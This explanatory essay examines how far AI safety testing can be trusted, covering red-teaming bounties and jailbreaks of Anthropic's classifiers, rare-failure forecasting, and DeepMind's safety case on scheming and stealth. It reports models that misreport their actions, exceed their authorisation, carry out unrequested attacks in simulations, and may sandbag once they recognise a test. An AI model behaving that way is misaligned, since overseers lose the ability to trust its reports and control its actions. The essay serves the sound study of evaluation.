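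Their paper also describes a way to use fewer trials. The tester checks the evidence as it comes in and stops once it is strong enough, instead of fixing the number of trials in advance. When the capability is absent, this takes up to 40 percent fewer trials on average. Testing for many capabilities requires more trials, because each additional capability is another chance for a lucky pass. The simplest correction divides the permitted 5 percent risk of error among them. With ten capabilities, each gets 0.5 percent, and the rule of three becomes roughly a rule of 5.3, so each capability needs about 77 percent more clean trials.

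Running more trials does not fix poor elicitation, and Barnett and Thiergart say there is no principled way to tell whether testers have elicited a model's best performance.

### Three billion hours without a failure

Aviation engineers faced the same arithmetic decades earlier. *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) discusses a requirement that critical aircraft systems have fewer than 10^-9 catastrophic failures per hour. Even at that rate, the chance of at least one such failure in a given system is about one in ten across a fleet of 1,000 aircraft over 30 years, and each aircraft has many such systems.

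By the rule of three, showing with 95 percent confidence that a failure rate is below 10^-9 an hour takes about 3 × 10^9 hours of testing without a failure. That is about 340,000 years for one computer, or 340 years for a thousand. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, a 1993 paper by Butler and Finelli from NASA's Langley Research Center, considers a stricter requirement, a failure probability of 10^-9 over a ten-hour flight. Waiting for even one failure would take over a million years on average with one copy of the system, or 114 years with 10,000 copies.

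It makes sense to give software a failure rate even though it doesn't wear out. Butler and Finelli agree that a program either meets its specification or doesn't. But the inputs arrive unpredictably, and some of them trigger faults, so the failures look random to anyone watching the whole system. For the same reason, testers can speak of a language model's failure rate even if its weights never change.

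Littlewood and Strigini ask what someone with no prior opinion should believe about a system that has run for a period without failing. Under their model of this ignorance, the system has an even chance of running for as long again before its first failure, so a thousand hours without failure give even odds of another thousand. An engineer who expects a million hours after testing for only a thousand must practically have believed in the million before the test began, and would need good evidence for that belief.

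Repairing faults as they turn up doesn't solve the problem. In an experiment that Butler and Finelli use, a program failed on 98 percent of inputs after its first bug was removed, and on 0.08 percent after its sixth. Extending the trend, they estimated that the program would meet their requirement after 23 bugs were removed, and that finding the last of them would take about 340,000 years. The bugs that cause the most failures tend to appear early, so each repair improves the program less than the one before. In some large systems that Littlewood and Strigini cite, about a third of the faults caused an error only once in 5,000 years of running. A repair can also introduce a new fault, and Littlewood and Strigini see no way to be confident that it hasn't except to run the program for a long time again. Burden makes a similar complaint about retraining a model after each round of red-teaming.

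Language models have one advantage here. Butler and Finelli note that testing can establish very low failure rates for a slow system that testers can run quickly. If a program receives one input a month and each test takes a tenth of a second, the expected test time for their requirement falls to 16 days. This doesn't help with an aircraft's control computer, which receives ten or more inputs a second. But a developer can run many copies of a language model at once, and deployed models already handle billions of queries a day. Three billion test prompts could therefore be feasible, unlike three billion hours of testing. The obstacles are the cost, the need for prompts that resemble real ones, and the scoring. Even a scorer that wrongly flags only one harmless answer in a million would raise about 3,000 false alarms.

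A developer might want that many prompts because people use the model so often. A clean AdvBench result is compatible with a failure rate of 0.57 percent, which would mean 5.7 million failures in a billion uses. A rate of one in a million would still mean a thousand. To show with 95 percent confidence that the expected number is no more than one, the developer would need three billion clean prompts. Whether a thousand failures are acceptable depends on what they are. A thousand rude answers would embarrass the company, but a thousand sets of usable instructions for a chemical weapon could be a catastrophe. The premise that safety requires no failures at all is much more plausible for failures like the weapon instructions.

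### Forecasting from near misses

All these calculations use only whether the model passed or failed each prompt. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) get more information from each prompt by measuring how close the model came to failing. Most of them worked at Anthropic, and they tested the company's own models. They define a prompt's elicitation probability as the chance that a random answer to it shows the unwanted behaviour. Two prompts may both produce a refusal when tried once, even though one would produce a harmful answer once in a hundred attempts and the other once in a billion.

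Hydrologists do something similar when they estimate the worst flood in a century from a few decades of river levels. Both methods use extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample. Jones and colleagues convert each elicitation probability p into a score, −log(−log p), which rises as p rises. They then take the ten highest scores in the evaluation and fit a straight line

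log S(ψ) = aψ + b,

where S(ψ) is the share of prompts that score above ψ. To forecast the worst prompt among n, they set S equal to 1/n and read off the score.

In an invented example, the worst prompt in a hundred has an elicitation probability of 10^-8 and the worst in a thousand has 10^-6, so the exponent has shrunk by a quarter. Extending the line to forecast larger samples shrinks the exponent by another quarter with each further factor of ten. The worst prompt in 10,000 should then have a probability of 10^-4.5, and the worst in 100,000 about 10^-3.4, or one in 2,400. A developer could predict this even if the model had refused every prompt in the test.

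In their main experiment, Jones and colleagues generated 100,000 prompts for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. To save time, they usually measured the probability of one specific harmful sentence, which they could calculate without generating answers. When they used 900 prompts to forecast the risk across 90,000, 86 percent of the misuse predictions were within a factor of ten of the true risk. For the worst single prompt, across a wider range of test sizes, 72 percent of predictions were that close. The average error for the worst prompt was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50, so some of the misses must have been very large. The forecasts were too low 34 percent of the time, compared with 72 percent for a simpler method that fits a bell curve to all the scores.

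In a smaller, more realistic experiment, Jones and colleagues sampled actual answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku and checked whether a telltale word appeared. The forecasts were right 75 percent of the time about whether the worst prompt would produce the word in more than half of its answers.

These experiments extrapolated by at most a factor of a thousand. The evaluation and deployment prompts came from the same source, and the simulated attackers did not adapt to the model's answers. The forecast thus improves on the assumption of independent trials from the deployment distribution but doesn't remove it.

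Measuring tiny elicitation probabilities from real answers takes a very large number of samples. Angell and colleagues need fewer because they alter a model's internal activity so that it gives harmful answers more often. They sample from this unsafe version and weight each answer by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the unsafe one. The weighted average estimates the original model's failure rate. With 500 samples, they could estimate probabilities of around one in 10,000. The method requires access to the model's parameters, and its results still depend on a fallible scorer. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) proposes another way to estimate these probabilities and suggests using the estimates in the forecasts of Jones and colleagues.

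Angell and colleagues also predicted the worst case on unseen prompts fairly accurately. However, they randomly divided 7,725 rewordings of 309 requests into a test set and a deployment set. Nearly every request must have had versions in both, so this was easier than predicting how a model will respond to a new kind of request.

The forecast of Jones and colleagues did badly on a harder test. In *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) applied it to real user prompts that a public dataset had marked as toxic, and measured the probability that a model's answer would begin with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models tested, which ranged from 270 million to 32 billion parameters. In one example, which they chose because the error was large, the forecast used 250 prompts to predict the worst of 2,050 and was too low by a factor of about 60.

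Schwarzer and Niekum explain how this can happen. The forecast assumes that the highest scores continue along a straight line, and that the evaluation includes the kinds of prompts that will cause the worst failures in deployment. Suppose one prompt in a hundred million makes a model likely to comply with a request it should refuse. A test of a million prompts will probably contain none of these, while ten billion prompts in deployment will contain about a hundred. If the model's scores on common prompts reveal little about its scores on these rare ones, no method that uses only the common prompts can predict the failures, even if the scores on those prompts fit the line well.

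To fix this, they train the model itself so that its worst scores fall where the line predicts. In a game where users try to make a model reveal a secret password, this reduced the squared error of the forecast by a factor of about 60. But training without a safeguard improved the forecast while making the model worse, raising the highest probability of a leak from 0.11 to over 0.5. Their main method therefore blocks the part of each training signal that would raise a risk score. On the toxic prompts, they used a version that changes the model as little as possible, and the squared error fell by a factor of about three. The largest model they trained had 8 billion parameters, and they leave tests on frontier models to future work.

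## Red-teaming before release: Anthropic's jailbreak bounty and GPT-6.1 Astra

Real attackers don't take their prompts from a benchmark, so developers also pay people to attack their systems. Anthropic ran two large exercises of this kind on its Constitutional Classifiers, AI models that read a user's conversation with the main model and cut it off if it looks dangerous.

In both exercises, participants looked for a universal jailbreak, a single method of prompting that gets past the safeguards on nearly every dangerous request in a field. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) explain in *Constitutional Classifiers* why Anthropic concentrated on these. They were worried that someone without scientific training would try to make a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. That person would need detailed, correct answers to a long series of questions, so a method that works on all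 of them is much more dangerous than one leaked answer.

### A private round and a public one

For the private round, Anthropic invited 405 of 800 applicants, and about 183 took an active part. They could earn up to $15,000 for getting the model to answer ten forbidden questions. A universal jailbreak had to produce answers to all ten, each with at least half the detail that a model without safeguards would give. Participants could see which of their answers had passed and then try once more, which is more help than a real attacker would get. Sharma and colleagues estimate that participants spent about 4,700 hours on the task over two months, though the figure could be anywhere from 3,200 to 7,400. They submitted 113 reports, none of which described a jailbreak that worked on all ten questions.

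The result was clean only for universal jailbreaks. Nine reports had half-detailed answers to more than six of the questions. Another seemed to contain a universal jailbreak until Anthropic traced it to a fault in its system setup, which let users receive up to 128 more tokens after a classifier had flagged the answer. Anthropic didn't count this because the classifier had worked correctly, but the answers would have been just as useful to an attacker. However, Sharma and colleagues think the best reports mostly exploited weaknesses in the marking, for example with answers that gained marks by being very long.

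Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), the company's announcement of the work, gives the results of the public round, which ran for a week in February 2025. This time all eight questions were about chemical weapons, and 339 people spent roughly 3,700 hours on them. Nobody got through all eight in the first five days, but four participants did in the last two. Anthropic judged that one of them had used a universal jailbreak and another a borderline case. The company paid the four a total of $55,000.

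The two rounds probably tested different versions of the system. The private round used a prototype that refused about 44 percent of ordinary traffic to Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, which made it useless as a product. Anthropic then built a version that raised refusals by only 0.38 percentage points. This version blocked over 95 percent of 10,000 computer-generated attacks, but Sharma and colleagues warn that human red-teamers had not yet targeted it. Anthropic doesn't identify the exact version used in the public round, though the range of topics had certainly narrowed. The public round therefore overturned the conclusion many readers would have drawn from the private one, that the method could withstand thousands of hours of skilled attack, but it did not strictly refute the result for the prototype.

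The two results would have been compatible even if the versions had been identical. If testers find one universal jailbreak per 3,700 hours on average, they have a 44 percent chance of finding none in 3,000 hours. This estimate is crude because it assigns every hour the same chance of success, although testers differ in skill and learn as they go.

### Hours of searching as a measure

An exercise like Anthropic's measures how much effort testers of a given skill need to find a failure. If they find none, the effort they spent is a lower limit on what they would need. Burglary ratings for safes work similarly. A 30-minute rating means that skilled testers with specified tools worked on the safe for 30 minutes and failed to get in. A buyer can compare the 30 minutes with the time a guard needs to arrive, even though the rating doesn't show that the safe is impossible to open.

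The *Frontier AI Trends Report* from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, shows how much the effort needed to jailbreak a model can change. AISI attacked two leading systems released six months apart, asking for help with biological misuse. An expert needed 10 minutes to get a universal jailbreak working against the first and over seven hours against the second, about 40 times as long. AISI expects a novice would take far longer.

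The improvement is uneven. Some recent systems still fail against basic jailbreaks that anyone can find, and requests outside biology are often much easier to get through. AISI has found a universal jailbreak for every system it has tested. The Decoder reported that in 2026 AISI's researchers took six hours to develop a jailbreak for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 that worked on every malicious cybersecurity request OpenAI had flagged. OpenAI then updated its safeguards, but a configuration problem kept AISI from checking the final version. This test and the seven-hour one involved different kinds of request, so their similar times don't show that progress has stopped.

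The expert needed only 10 minutes because somebody had already published the weakness. Attackers have to find a method only once, and if it spreads, everyone else can use it with almost no effort. A week's work by 339 volunteers is also small compared with what millions of users could do in a year.

Anthropic points out that its public challenge was in some ways easier than a real attack. An automated grader told participants at once whether an answer was detailed enough, whereas someone who wanted to make a weapon would have to try the instructions to find out. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week, although in normal operation it could investigate users who repeatedly trigger them and fix weaknesses it learned of. These are good reasons to care how much effort it takes to find a jailbreak. A defence that takes 30 hours to break gives a company 30 hours to notice the attacker,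 provided the attacker has to search on the company's own system.

The effort needed to jailbreak a system can also fall while the system stays the same. In February 2026 the UK AI Security Institute announced an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. A figure in expert hours therefore depends on the tools those experts had at the time.

### The classifiers that came next

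Anthropic has since replaced the 2025 classifiers. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) attacked the older design again, then three newer ones. The last of these now guards Claude Sonnet 4.5. They counted an attack as high-risk if it got answers to more than five of eight questions with half the detail of an unguarded model's answers. In the table, a universal attack is one that got answers that detailed to all eight questions.

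| System | Attempts by red-teamers | High-risk attacks found | Universal attacks among them | Reported time to find |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older design | 695,000 | 13 | 4 | 27 hours on average for the universal ones |
| One classifier for the whole exchange | 226,000 | 2 | 1 | 100 hours for the universal one |
| Two-stage version | 569,000 | 5 | 0 | 33 hours on average |
| Final version | 198,000 | 1 | 0 | 30 hours |

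Cunningham and colleagues regard the final version as the most robust of the four because it has the lowest rate of high-risk attacks per attempt. But the counts are small. If such attacks occurred at random at the second system's rate, 198,000 attempts would produce one or none about 48 percent of the time. At the older design's rate, they would do so about 12 percent of the time. The red-teamers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the final version without finding a universal jailbreak, which by the rule of three is compatible with a rate as high as one every 580 hours or so. Anthropic also changed the questions and the bounty's terms between some rounds, which makes the comparison even less certain.

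The two-stage version is the best evidence that the result depends on who is searching. Bounty participants found no universal jailbreak for it in 569,000 attempts. Cunningham and colleagues report in a footnote that expert red-teamers outside the bounty found some, with substantial effort and automated tools. Here both groups almost certainly attacked the same system, so different versions can't explain the difference in results.

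### What repairs leave behind

Developers repair the faults that red-teamers find, but the number of repairs is weak evidence of how many faults remain. A long list of repairs can mean either that the search was thorough or that the system had many faults.

Proofreaders face the same problem, but two of them working separately can estimate how many errors they have both missed. Suppose one finds 20 errors, the other finds 15, and 12 of these are on both lists. The second proofreader caught 60 percent of the errors the first one found, so probably caught about 60 percent of all the errors. That puts the total at about 25, of which the two have found 23. If only three errors were on both lists, the second proofreader's catch rate would be 15 percent, the estimated total would be 100, and about 68 errors would remain. A list of corrections that doesn't show the overlap can't be used to make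 this estimate.

Red-teaming seldom produces an overlap between teams' findings that can be used to estimate how many weaknesses remain. Developers often fix a weakness before the next team arrives, so that team can't find it again. Jailbreaks are also hard to count, since a reworded attack might exploit the same weakness or a new one. The classifiers stayed the same throughout Anthropic's public challenge, but it produced only one clearly universal jailbreak, which is too few for an estimate. And if testers tend to think of the same attacks, their findings will overlap heavily even if many unusual attacks remain undiscovered.

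In the weeks before Claude Fable 5's release in June 2026, for example, the US government, AISI, outside companies and Anthropic's own staff spent thousands of hours in total attacking the model's safeguards. In a statement on access to the model, Anthropic reported that no tester had found a universal jailbreak. Three days after the release, the US government put export controls on the model. It had learned that researchers at Amazon had bypassed the safeguards and got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it suspended access for everyone until July.

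The bypass was narrow, so it did not contradict the earlier result. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), several weaker models could find the same vulnerabilities. The company trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in over 99 percent of cases, but that figure covers only one technique, which Anthropic already knew about. Anthropic expects people to find more jailbreaks, including some harmful ones, and thinks it is probably impossible to make any AI model fully resistant to them.

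### The release OpenAI called off

The first half of Dijkstra's maxim, that testing shows the presence of bugs, matters as much as the second to a developer deciding whether to release a model. On 28 September 2026 OpenAI said it had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model planned for October that would have done complex tasks in ChatGPT and the coding product Codex with less human help. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that OpenAI's internal tests found the model more deceptive than its predecessor. The model sometimes gave an inaccurate account of what it had done, and it tended to go beyond the tasks it was authorized to perform without checking with the user.

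Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, told the *Wall Street Journal* that GPT-6.1 Astra "didn't quite meet the bar in terms of staying within scope and authorisation". Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns* reports that the model did worse than the previous version on two safety evaluations, which it doesn't name, and calls this a rare case of a major developer holding back a model on safety grounds. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* adds that the model sometimes used external tools when this was unsafe, but was better at persisting with hard tasks. Jain described a trade-off between persistence and staying within limits.

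Most of the doubts about clean results don't apply to a finding like this. OpenAI had already seen failures, so it didn't need a sample large enough to rule out rare ones. It also didn't matter much whether the testers had brought out the model's worst behaviour, since the behaviour they found was bad enough. If OpenAI had taken the maxim to mean that tests are worthless, it would have had no reason to stop.

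A failed test still doesn't settle what the developer should do. AISI tested the earlier GPT-6 Astra in simulations before its public release. Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns* reports that the model completed an unrequested attack on simulated software suppliers in 29.2 percent of runs. The figure was 6.3 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol and zero for GPT-5.5, on a smaller set of tests. OpenAI nevertheless released GPT-6 Astra. AISI had run these tests without the standard safeguards, and it noted that the model might have behaved differently because it suspected a simulation. A model may do things in a suspected simulation that it would avoid elsewhere, so interpreting a bad result also depends somewhat on assuming that the model doesn't react to being tested. Jain's "bar" also implies that OpenAI tolerates some failures and must decide how many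 and what kind.

### A rule for releasing models

A critic can object that a developer that withholds some models because of bad test results will release others because their results were good enough, so a clean result still serves as grounds for release. Anthropic does rely on such results to some extent. In an account of how well its safeguards work, it cites red-teaming of earlier versions of its classifiers and tests of the systems it was about to release. But it also keeps a bounty open and pays outside firms to watch forums and black markets for signs of new jailbreaks, which would make little sense if it regarded clean results as final.

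Suppose a developer applies such a rule to new models that each have a 20 percent chance of a serious flaw, and its test detects the flaw 70 percent of the time and never raises a false alarm. Out of 100 such models, 20 have the flaw. The test catches 14 of these and misses six, and it passes all 80 sound models. Of the 86 models that pass, six, or about 7 percent, are flawed, down from 20 percent without the test.

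Dijkstra's maxim holds here, since a model that passes may still have the flaw. But passing has lowered the chance that it has the flaw from 20 percent to 7 percent, which supports releasing it. Whether 7 percent is low enough depends on the flaw. A company might accept that risk for a tendency to write bad code, but hardly for a weakness that could help someone make a nerve agent. To get the risk below 1 percent with a single test, the developer would need one that detects the flaw at least 96 percent of the time.

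A second test with the same 70 percent detection rate would lower the risk to about 2 percent if its misses were independent of the first test's. If it missed the same flaws as the first, the risk would stay at 7 percent. This is a reason to bring in outside experts with their own tools, as with the two-stage classifiers, instead of giving the same testers more time.

The 20 and 70 percent figures are invented. Long, unsuccessful searches by skilled people are a reason to think a real test's detection rate is high, but we can't calculate the rate from them. It may also be much lower for a deliberately hidden flaw, since models can underperform on tests when instructed to. The UK AI Security Institute has not caught a model doing so unprompted.

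Retesting after repairs can make a pass weaker evidence that a model is free of the flaw. Suppose the developer retrains every model that fails and then runs the same test again. If retraining always removes the flaw, all 100 models eventually pass and only the six missed at the start are flawed. But if retraining only changes how a model behaves on the test and leaves the flaw in place, a flawed model has a new 30 percent chance of passing each retest, so all 20 eventually pass. The risk among released models is then 20 percent, the same as without testing. OpenAI will face this problem if it retrains GPT-6.1 Astra and measures it on the same two evaluations. A pass on new tests that played no part in the retraining would be better evidence that the flaw is gone.

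## Google DeepMind's safety case: claiming that a capability is absent

OpenAI tested how GPT-6.1 Astra tended to behave. Developers also use tests to argue that a model could not cause a certain harm, however it tended to behave, because it lacks an ability the harm requires. Similarly, parents can leave a high medicine cabinet unlocked while their baby can't stand up, whatever the baby would do with the contents.

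Mary Phuong and colleagues at Google DeepMind published a safety case of this kind in *Evaluating Frontier Models for Stealth and Situational Awareness* (2025). It addresses the risk that Google's model Gemini 2.5 Pro would scheme, meaning covertly pursue aims that its developer did not intend. They argue that the model could not cause severe harm even if it had such aims. This avoids the need to show that it has none, which would be hard because, according to Barnett and Thiergart, we lack even theoretical methods for measuring what an AI system is inclined to do.

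Phuong and colleagues first argue that scheming can cause severe harm only if the model has two abilities. Google's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) restates the argument and lists sabotaging code, research or decisions as three routes to such harm. Google argues that these require "basic situational awareness and top human-level stealth". Situational awareness is a model's ability to work out and use relevant details of its deployment, and stealth is its ability to get round oversight. Phuong and colleagues then use tests to argue that Gemini 2.5 Pro falls short in at least one of these abilities.

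The standard for stealth comes from a comparison with employees. Oversight has historically stopped all but the most skilled people from sabotaging their company, so Phuong and colleagues infer that an AI model under similar oversight would need the same skill to do so.

Because the harm requires both abilities, the case holds if either is missing. Suppose there is a 20 percent chance that the model has stealth despite the test results, and the same chance that it has situational awareness. If the two are independent, the chance that it has both is 4 percent. But if the testers were bad at bringing out the model's abilities, they probably underestimated both, so requiring two abilities adds little protection.

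### Sixteen tests, fifty attempts each

*Gemini 2.5* (2025) reports the results. Google ran five tests of stealth and eleven of situational awareness, and gave the model 50 attempts at each, with added software that helped it reason and plan.

A stealth test gives the model a devious objective and checks whether the model can achieve it without raising suspicion. In one test, the model handles customer support requests and could resolve more of them by cheating, but an overseer may catch it. Google compares the model's scores with those of people who did the same tests. Many of the awareness tests check whether the model can notice that its set-up is limiting it and do something about that.

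Gemini 2.5 Pro solved two of the five stealth tests and two of the eleven awareness tests. It succeeded in about 44 percent of attempts on one stealth test and about 35 percent on another, which Google describes as similar to human performance. It failed every attempt at eight of the awareness tests, and its best result on the other three was 42 percent. Google concluded that the model was not competent enough across the two kinds of test to reach the level of concern.

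*Gemini 2.5* doesn't state how many successes count as solving a test. One is apparently not enough for the awareness tests, because the model succeeded at least once on three of them but is credited with solving only two. One success is enough in the paper's cybersecurity tests. Requiring more successes makes it easier to conclude that an ability is absent.

The stricter rule is reasonable for stealth, because a saboteur that succeeds once in 50 attempts will probably be caught before it succeeds. It is less reasonable for awareness, because a model that overlooks something about its situation doesn't necessarily alert anyone, and a company that uses the model every day gives it far more than 50 chances. By the rule of three, 50 straight failures are compatible with a success rate of up to about 6 percent per attempt.

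### The external review

*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) examines how well these results support the argument. Six reviewers each spent about a day a week on the review for three months. They worked from published documents, except that DeepMind clarified its main claim before they started and had a chance to comment on a draft.

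For each claim, the reviewers asked whether the test results would be more likely if the claim were true than if it were false. Kaur makes the same comparison numerically, with likelihood ratios. The reviewers answered in words because they thought the probabilities would be highly subjective and because the tests overlap. Their options were strong, moderate or weak confirmation, neutral, and disconfirmation.

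| Claim | Support for stealth | Support for situational awareness |
|---|---|---|
| The tests measure the ability that matters | Moderate | Weak |
| The model does badly on the tests | Moderate | Moderate |
| The model lacks the ability in deployment | Weak | Weak |

Most of the support for DeepMind's claim about stealth comes from two tests, one of covering up and one of evading a monitor. A model with top human-level stealth should have done much better on both than Gemini 2.5 Pro did. A third test involves long-term planning, so a model could fail it for reasons that have little to do with stealth. On the remaining two, Gemini 2.5 Pro did about as well as people, which the reviewers count as weak evidence against the claim. The comparison with people is also uncertain because, as Phuong and colleagues acknowledge, DeepMind had only a few noisy human results.

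Nine of the eleven awareness tests are versions of the same task, so the reviewers count about three distinct tests. A model that understands its situation might still fail because it gives up too soon or uses its tools badly. Most of the tests take place in a single session, whereas a deployed model can learn about its surroundings from its instructions, its stored memory and earlier sessions.

Barrett and colleagues make a similar complaint about the whole case. DeepMind mainly tested the model by itself, but a company deploys it with memory, tools, permissions and monitoring software. Someone may give the model a password or a description of the network that it could not have found alone. The case covers "internal deployment", but the reviewers could not tell whether that meant only DeepMind or all of Google, which has roughly 185,000 employees. They also could not be sure that the results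 would hold for later versions, because Google ran these tests on a preview from March 2025 and applied its conclusion to versions up to June.

### Whether sabotage takes great stealth

The reviewers also dispute that severe harm requires top human-level stealth. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers and cost an estimated $2 billion or more in the United Kingdom alone. In 2012 faulty software at the trading firm Knight Capital sent more than four million orders to the market in 45 minutes, and the firm lost over $460 million. In both cases a bad change got through the ordinary checks although nobody was hiding it, so a deliberately harmful change might not need much stealth.

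How much this weakens DeepMind's argument depends on what counts as severe harm, which Phuong and colleagues do not define. The reviewers used their own threshold of $1 billion in losses or at least 100 deaths. CrowdStrike's update meets that threshold, but Knight Capital lost less than $500 million. Elsewhere, DeepMind has described severe harms as incidents that "significantly harm humanity", and neither example clearly fits that description. The objection is therefore strong against a claim that a model could not cause billion-dollar losses, but weaker against a claim that it could not cause a catastrophe for humanity.

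### A deployment decision or a research exercise?

Barrett and colleagues judged the case by the standard they would apply to a decision to deploy a system, and set out to show that the system was not safe. They couldn't tell whether Google had used the case for such a decision or intended it only as research. The September 2025 version of Google's *Frontier Safety Framework*, the company's rules for managing severe risks, calls its misalignment thresholds exploratory and "intended for illustration only". When Google ran the tests on Gemini 3 Pro, it said it did not yet tie them to explicit criteria for accepting a risk, because the research was so new.

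However, Google publicly cited the results as evidence of safety. *Gemini 2.5* lists them beside results on weapons and cyberattacks, and concludes from all of them together that the model is unlikely to pose a significant risk of severe harm.

If the case was a research exercise, it is unfair to fault it for lacking the quantified risks and detailed system descriptions that an aviation regulator would expect. The reviewers praise its clear structure and thoughtful tests, and attribute the gaps to the state of the field. But whatever the purpose of the case, the test results only weakly support the claim about deployment. That weakness matters much more if somebody relied on the case to release a model.

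### An absent ability and an absent bug

Dijkstra's maxim applies to abilities with success and failure swapped, since a model's success on a test proves that it has the ability. Barnett and Thiergart, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, therefore accept evaluations as a lower bound on a model's abilities but not as an upper bound.

Testers also cannot list everything they would need to try to find a model's abilities, whereas the inputs to Dijkstra's multiplier were all known in advance. An ability might appear only with a better prompt, a new tool or further training, and some of these may not exist until after the tests are over. A new prompt or tool can raise a model's measured ability without changing its parameters.

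Barnett and Thiergart give an example from a benchmark on exploiting buffer overflows, a common software flaw in which a program writes past the end of the memory reserved for its data. OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo at first exploited 5 percent of the flaws. Another team later gave the same model better supporting software, and it exploited 71 percent on the first attempt and 100 percent when allowed several attempts. Treating the 5 percent as an upper limit would have understated the model's success rate by a factor of at least 14.

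That example shows what can go wrong when the first testers use a poor set-up. It is weaker evidence against the conclusions of testers who search hard for an ability and don't find it, but developers are often unsure how well they have searched. Anthropic (2025) claimed in a pilot risk report that its system had only weak abilities to deceive on complex tasks, but added that "we lack high confidence in our elicitation of these capabilities".

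Barnett and Thiergart add that a model can learn from its prompt. A model that narrowly fails at each part of a dangerous task may look safe, but could learn the missing skill while working on the task.

In one respect, though, it is easier to show that an ability is absent than that a bug is, because abilities have a rough order from easy to hard and a program's inputs don't. Someone who can't lift 50 kilograms can't lift 200, and a model that fails at a simple deception will usually fail at a much harder one. Barnett and Thiergart say that failing to elicit an ability is not, by itself, strong evidence that the model lacks it, which seems too pessimistic when the tests are far easier than the harmful act and skilled testers have tried many approaches. But the order is only rough, because AI systems may have a very different mix of abilities from people, as Barnett and Thiergart also point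 out.

A model might also fail a test on purpose. Anthropic's 2026 risk report says that its models sometimes recognised a test and changed their behaviour, and that they may do so more consistently than researchers believe (reported by Kumari in *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable*).

This possibility makes the awareness tests partly circular. A model needs some situational awareness to fail on purpose, so a tester who accepts its failures as genuine has already assumed that it has little. Barrett and colleagues object that DeepMind neither rules out deliberate failure nor uses any technique to prevent it. A defender could reply that a model has to reach this level of awareness gradually, and that earlier tests would have detected the first signs. This reply works only if the awareness grows slowly enough, and somebody tests often enough, to catch it before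 the model can fail on purpose.

### Training a model to pass

Testers can also train the model directly on the task and test it again. If the training works as intended, it pushes the model to do as well as it can. If the model still fails, a bad prompt or deliberate failure is then a less likely explanation.

Barnett and Thiergart accept that this might work when people can supply examples of success, such as known software vulnerabilities. It doesn't work for abilities beyond those of any human, or for new kinds of attack, because nobody can write the examples. This objection is less serious for DeepMind's case than for many others, because its threshold for stealth is the level of the best humans, which skilled people could in principle demonstrate.

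Such training makes failures more informative but successes harder to interpret, because a model that passes may have had the ability all along or may have learned it from the training. For misuse this often doesn't matter, because an attacker who can train the model can teach it the same thing. It matters more for scheming, where the question is what the model can do as deployed. The testers would also have created a model that is better at deceiving people, and they would have to guard it.

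### Abilities that a human attacker could draw out

A developer can also make the more modest claim that a model won't help a criminal build a weapon. To show this, the developer only has to find what the criminal could get the model to do, not everything the model could ever do. Barnett and Thiergart agree that this is possible in principle if the testers are better than the attackers at finding dangerous abilities. Testers can have advantages, including access to versions of the model without safety training and permission to train it further.

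Those advantages disappear if someone steals the model's parameters or the developer publishes them. Testers may also be better than amateurs but worse than a hostile state's specialists, whose skills are mostly secret. Barnett and Thiergart think current evaluations very probably miss important threats or fail to bring out what models can do. The current version of Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) requires evaluations to be conservative because other groups may put far more effort into drawing out abilities than Google's assessors do. Google makes an exception for AI research, where it doesn't expect anyone to try much harder than it does.

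A claim limited to human attackers doesn't help much with scheming, because the model itself would be using the ability. Barnett and Thiergart argue that a misaligned system might use abilities its testers never found. Their argument therefore applies more strongly to DeepMind's safety case than to a claim about amateur criminals. But a scheming model would still have to act through the tools and permissions the company gave it. Testers would have a better chance of seeing what the model could do if they tested it with those tools and permissions, and the reviewers complain that DeepMind mostly didn't.

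### Margins, and when the claim runs out

Google's main protection against underestimating a model is a safety margin. Google sets an alert threshold well below the level it considers dangerous, so that a model that stays under the threshold is unlikely to reach the dangerous level before the next round of tests.

The margin between the alert level and the dangerous level has to be larger than the likely error in the measured score. Suppose a developer considers it dangerous for a model to exploit 50 percent of a set of flaws and sets the alert at 20 percent. GPT-4 Turbo's first score of 5 percent would not have triggered the alert, although its score with better software was well over the dangerous level. A margin also assumes that warning signs appear before the dangerous ability. Barnett and Thiergart argue that the gap between them may be smaller than expected, or that a single advance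 may bring both at once.

Google's tests of its models' cyberattack capabilities show how a margin is supposed to work. In 2025, Gemini 2.5 Pro reached the alert threshold after solving six of twelve hard challenges. Google judged that the model was still below the dangerous level, but planned to test more often and sped up its protective measures. Gemini 3 Pro later solved eleven of the twelve, though none of thirteen newer challenges, and Google kept the protections in place. However, nobody can independently check that both models were below the dangerous level.

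The scheming scores are a less clear warning, because there were so few tests that a change of one is hard to interpret. Gemini 3 Pro solved three of the eleven awareness tests, one more than Gemini 2.5 Pro, but only one of four stealth tests. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, Google reported gains on its tests for AI research and misalignment but considered the model too inconsistent to qualify, according to the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz in *Gemini 3.1 Pro Aces Benchmarks, I Suppose*.

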